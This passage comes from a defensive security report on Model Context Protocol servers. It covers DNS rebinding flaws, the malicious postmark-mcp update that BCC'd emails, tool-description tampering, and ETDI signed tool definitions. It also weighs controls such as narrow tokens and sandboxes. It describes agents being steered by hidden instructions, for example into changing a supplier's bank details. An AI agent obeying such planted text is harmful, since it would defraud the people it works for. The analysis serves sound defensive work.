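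Model Context Protocol's transport rules mention only one of these two headers, `Origin`, and require servers to answer an invalid value with error 403. The official software kits were slow to turn on protection against DNS rebinding by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* reports that the TypeScript kit left it off until version 1.24.0. According to GitLab, version 1.23.0 fixed the same flaw in the Python kit, and Mondoo also lists it in the Go kit. All three cases concern HTTP servers that run locally without authentication, not servers that use stdio.

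Installing the new version doesn't protect every server. Developers who use the Python kit's lower-level components still have to turn the protection on themselves. Rapid7 describes CVE-2026-11624, a flaw in an MCP server that had no way to check the host. The update added a setting for permitted hosts, but that setting and the one for permitted origins both accept everything by default, and the server only prints a warning at startup.

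Requiring an access token also stops the attack, because the page doesn't have one. The browser won't supply a stored login either, since it keeps logins for `127.0.0.1` and `example.net` separate.

### Controls for the remaining risks

| Remaining risk | Most useful control | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| A local package turns malicious in an update | Exact version numbers, with a review before each change | Would have kept out postmark-mcp 1.0.16 |
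| A server changes its tool descriptions | Signed or pinned descriptions, with renewed approval | A design without published attack tests |
| A remote server turns malicious | Narrow access tokens, and a second source for important facts | Sound in principle, but limits the damage only |
| An honest server returns hostile content | Limits on moving data between tools, narrow tokens and sandboxing | Maloyan and Namiot's transfer ban stopped most attacks, but also much useful work |
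| A gateway alters messages | Signed messages or an enclave | Strong laboratory results, but only for model traffic |
| A web page calls a local server | `Host` and `Origin` checks, or a required token | Follows from how browsers work |

*ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface; Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for signed tool descriptions. The provider signs the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores a fingerprint of what the user approved. If the content or version number later changes, the client asks for approval again.

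Signing tool descriptions would stop a gateway from rewriting them, because the gateway doesn't have the provider's private key. The gateway could still change a tool's results, which the provider doesn't sign under this scheme. Bhatt and colleagues published sample code to show that the design is feasible, but they report no tests against attacks.

There is a larger gap in the postmark-mcp case. The added line changed the package's code but not necessarily its tool description. A malicious developer can sign that unchanged description with their own key, and the client would accept it. ETDI can include a fingerprint of the tool's programming interface, but adding a BCC address inside the code needn't change the interface either. If the developer declared a new version, the client would ask the user to approve the same email tool again, and the user would probably accept. ETDI would have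 helped only if the client had accepted only Postmark's key, because the impostor couldn't have signed with it.

Asking users to approve a tool again is most useful when they can see what changed, such as when an email tool suddenly starts requesting the contents of a file. To avoid approval fatigue, a company might send approval requests to an administrator instead of the user.

Narrow access tokens limit what a server, or an agent that has read hostile text, can do. Spinchange's notes on the official MCP security guidance list "scope minimization" among its principles, which means granting only the permissions a task needs. If the employee's token allows only reading, an instruction hidden in a delivery note can't make the agent change Norvik Paper's bank details. It could still make the agent read other records, so the token should cover as few records as possible. A narrow token would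 have done little against postmark-mcp, because the package needed permission to send emails and its attack used only that permission.

A sandbox around a local server can stop it from reading the user's files or contacting unlisted sites. It wouldn't have prevented the BCC copies, because they went through the one service the package had to reach. Crosley relays Liu and colleagues' view that sandboxes limit the damage after an agent runs a command but don't show where the command came from.

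Installing updates promptly removes known flaws, such as the missing protection against DNS rebinding, but postmark-mcp's users got the malicious code through an update. A company can install security fixes as soon as it has checked them and wait about two weeks before installing other new versions. Koi's findings were public before the end of September, so a two-week wait would have avoided version 1.0.16. The delay helps only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, and a company can't delay changes to remote servers, because their operators decide when to change the code.
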